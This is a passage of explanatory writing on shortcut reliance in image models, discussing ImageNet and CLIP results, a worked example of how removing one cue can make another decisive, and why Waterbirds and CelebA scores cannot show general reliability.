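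Li and colleagues found the same pattern in ImageNet, but the evidence is weaker. For example, training on altered backgrounds reduced the loss caused by changed backgrounds from 5.19 to 4.67 points but increased the effect of the Chinese watermark on carton pictures from 30 to 36 points. The test had 50 carton pictures, so that increase amounts to three of them.

Editing CLIP's vectors doesn't retrain the model, so the model can't learn to use another cue more. But removing one cue can still make another decisive. Suppose a pickup truck adds 2 to the score for "country car", a forest road adds 2 and a fire hydrant subtracts 3. The total is 1, and CLIP is right. Without the forest road, the total is −1, and CLIP is wrong because of the hydrant, although the hydrant's effect hasn't changed.

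A better score on Waterbirds therefore can't establish that a method has made CLIP more reliable in general. The dataset varies only the background, so the model could score better while depending more on something else. The same applies to the CelebA results of Chuang and colleagues, which measure errors by hair colour and gender but not by other attributes such as age or clothing. Yang and colleagues leave correcting several shortcuts at once as an open question. To answer it for CLIP, researchers would have to measure the model's reliance on every cue they can identify before and after a correction, including on pictures in which two or more cues conflict with the label.
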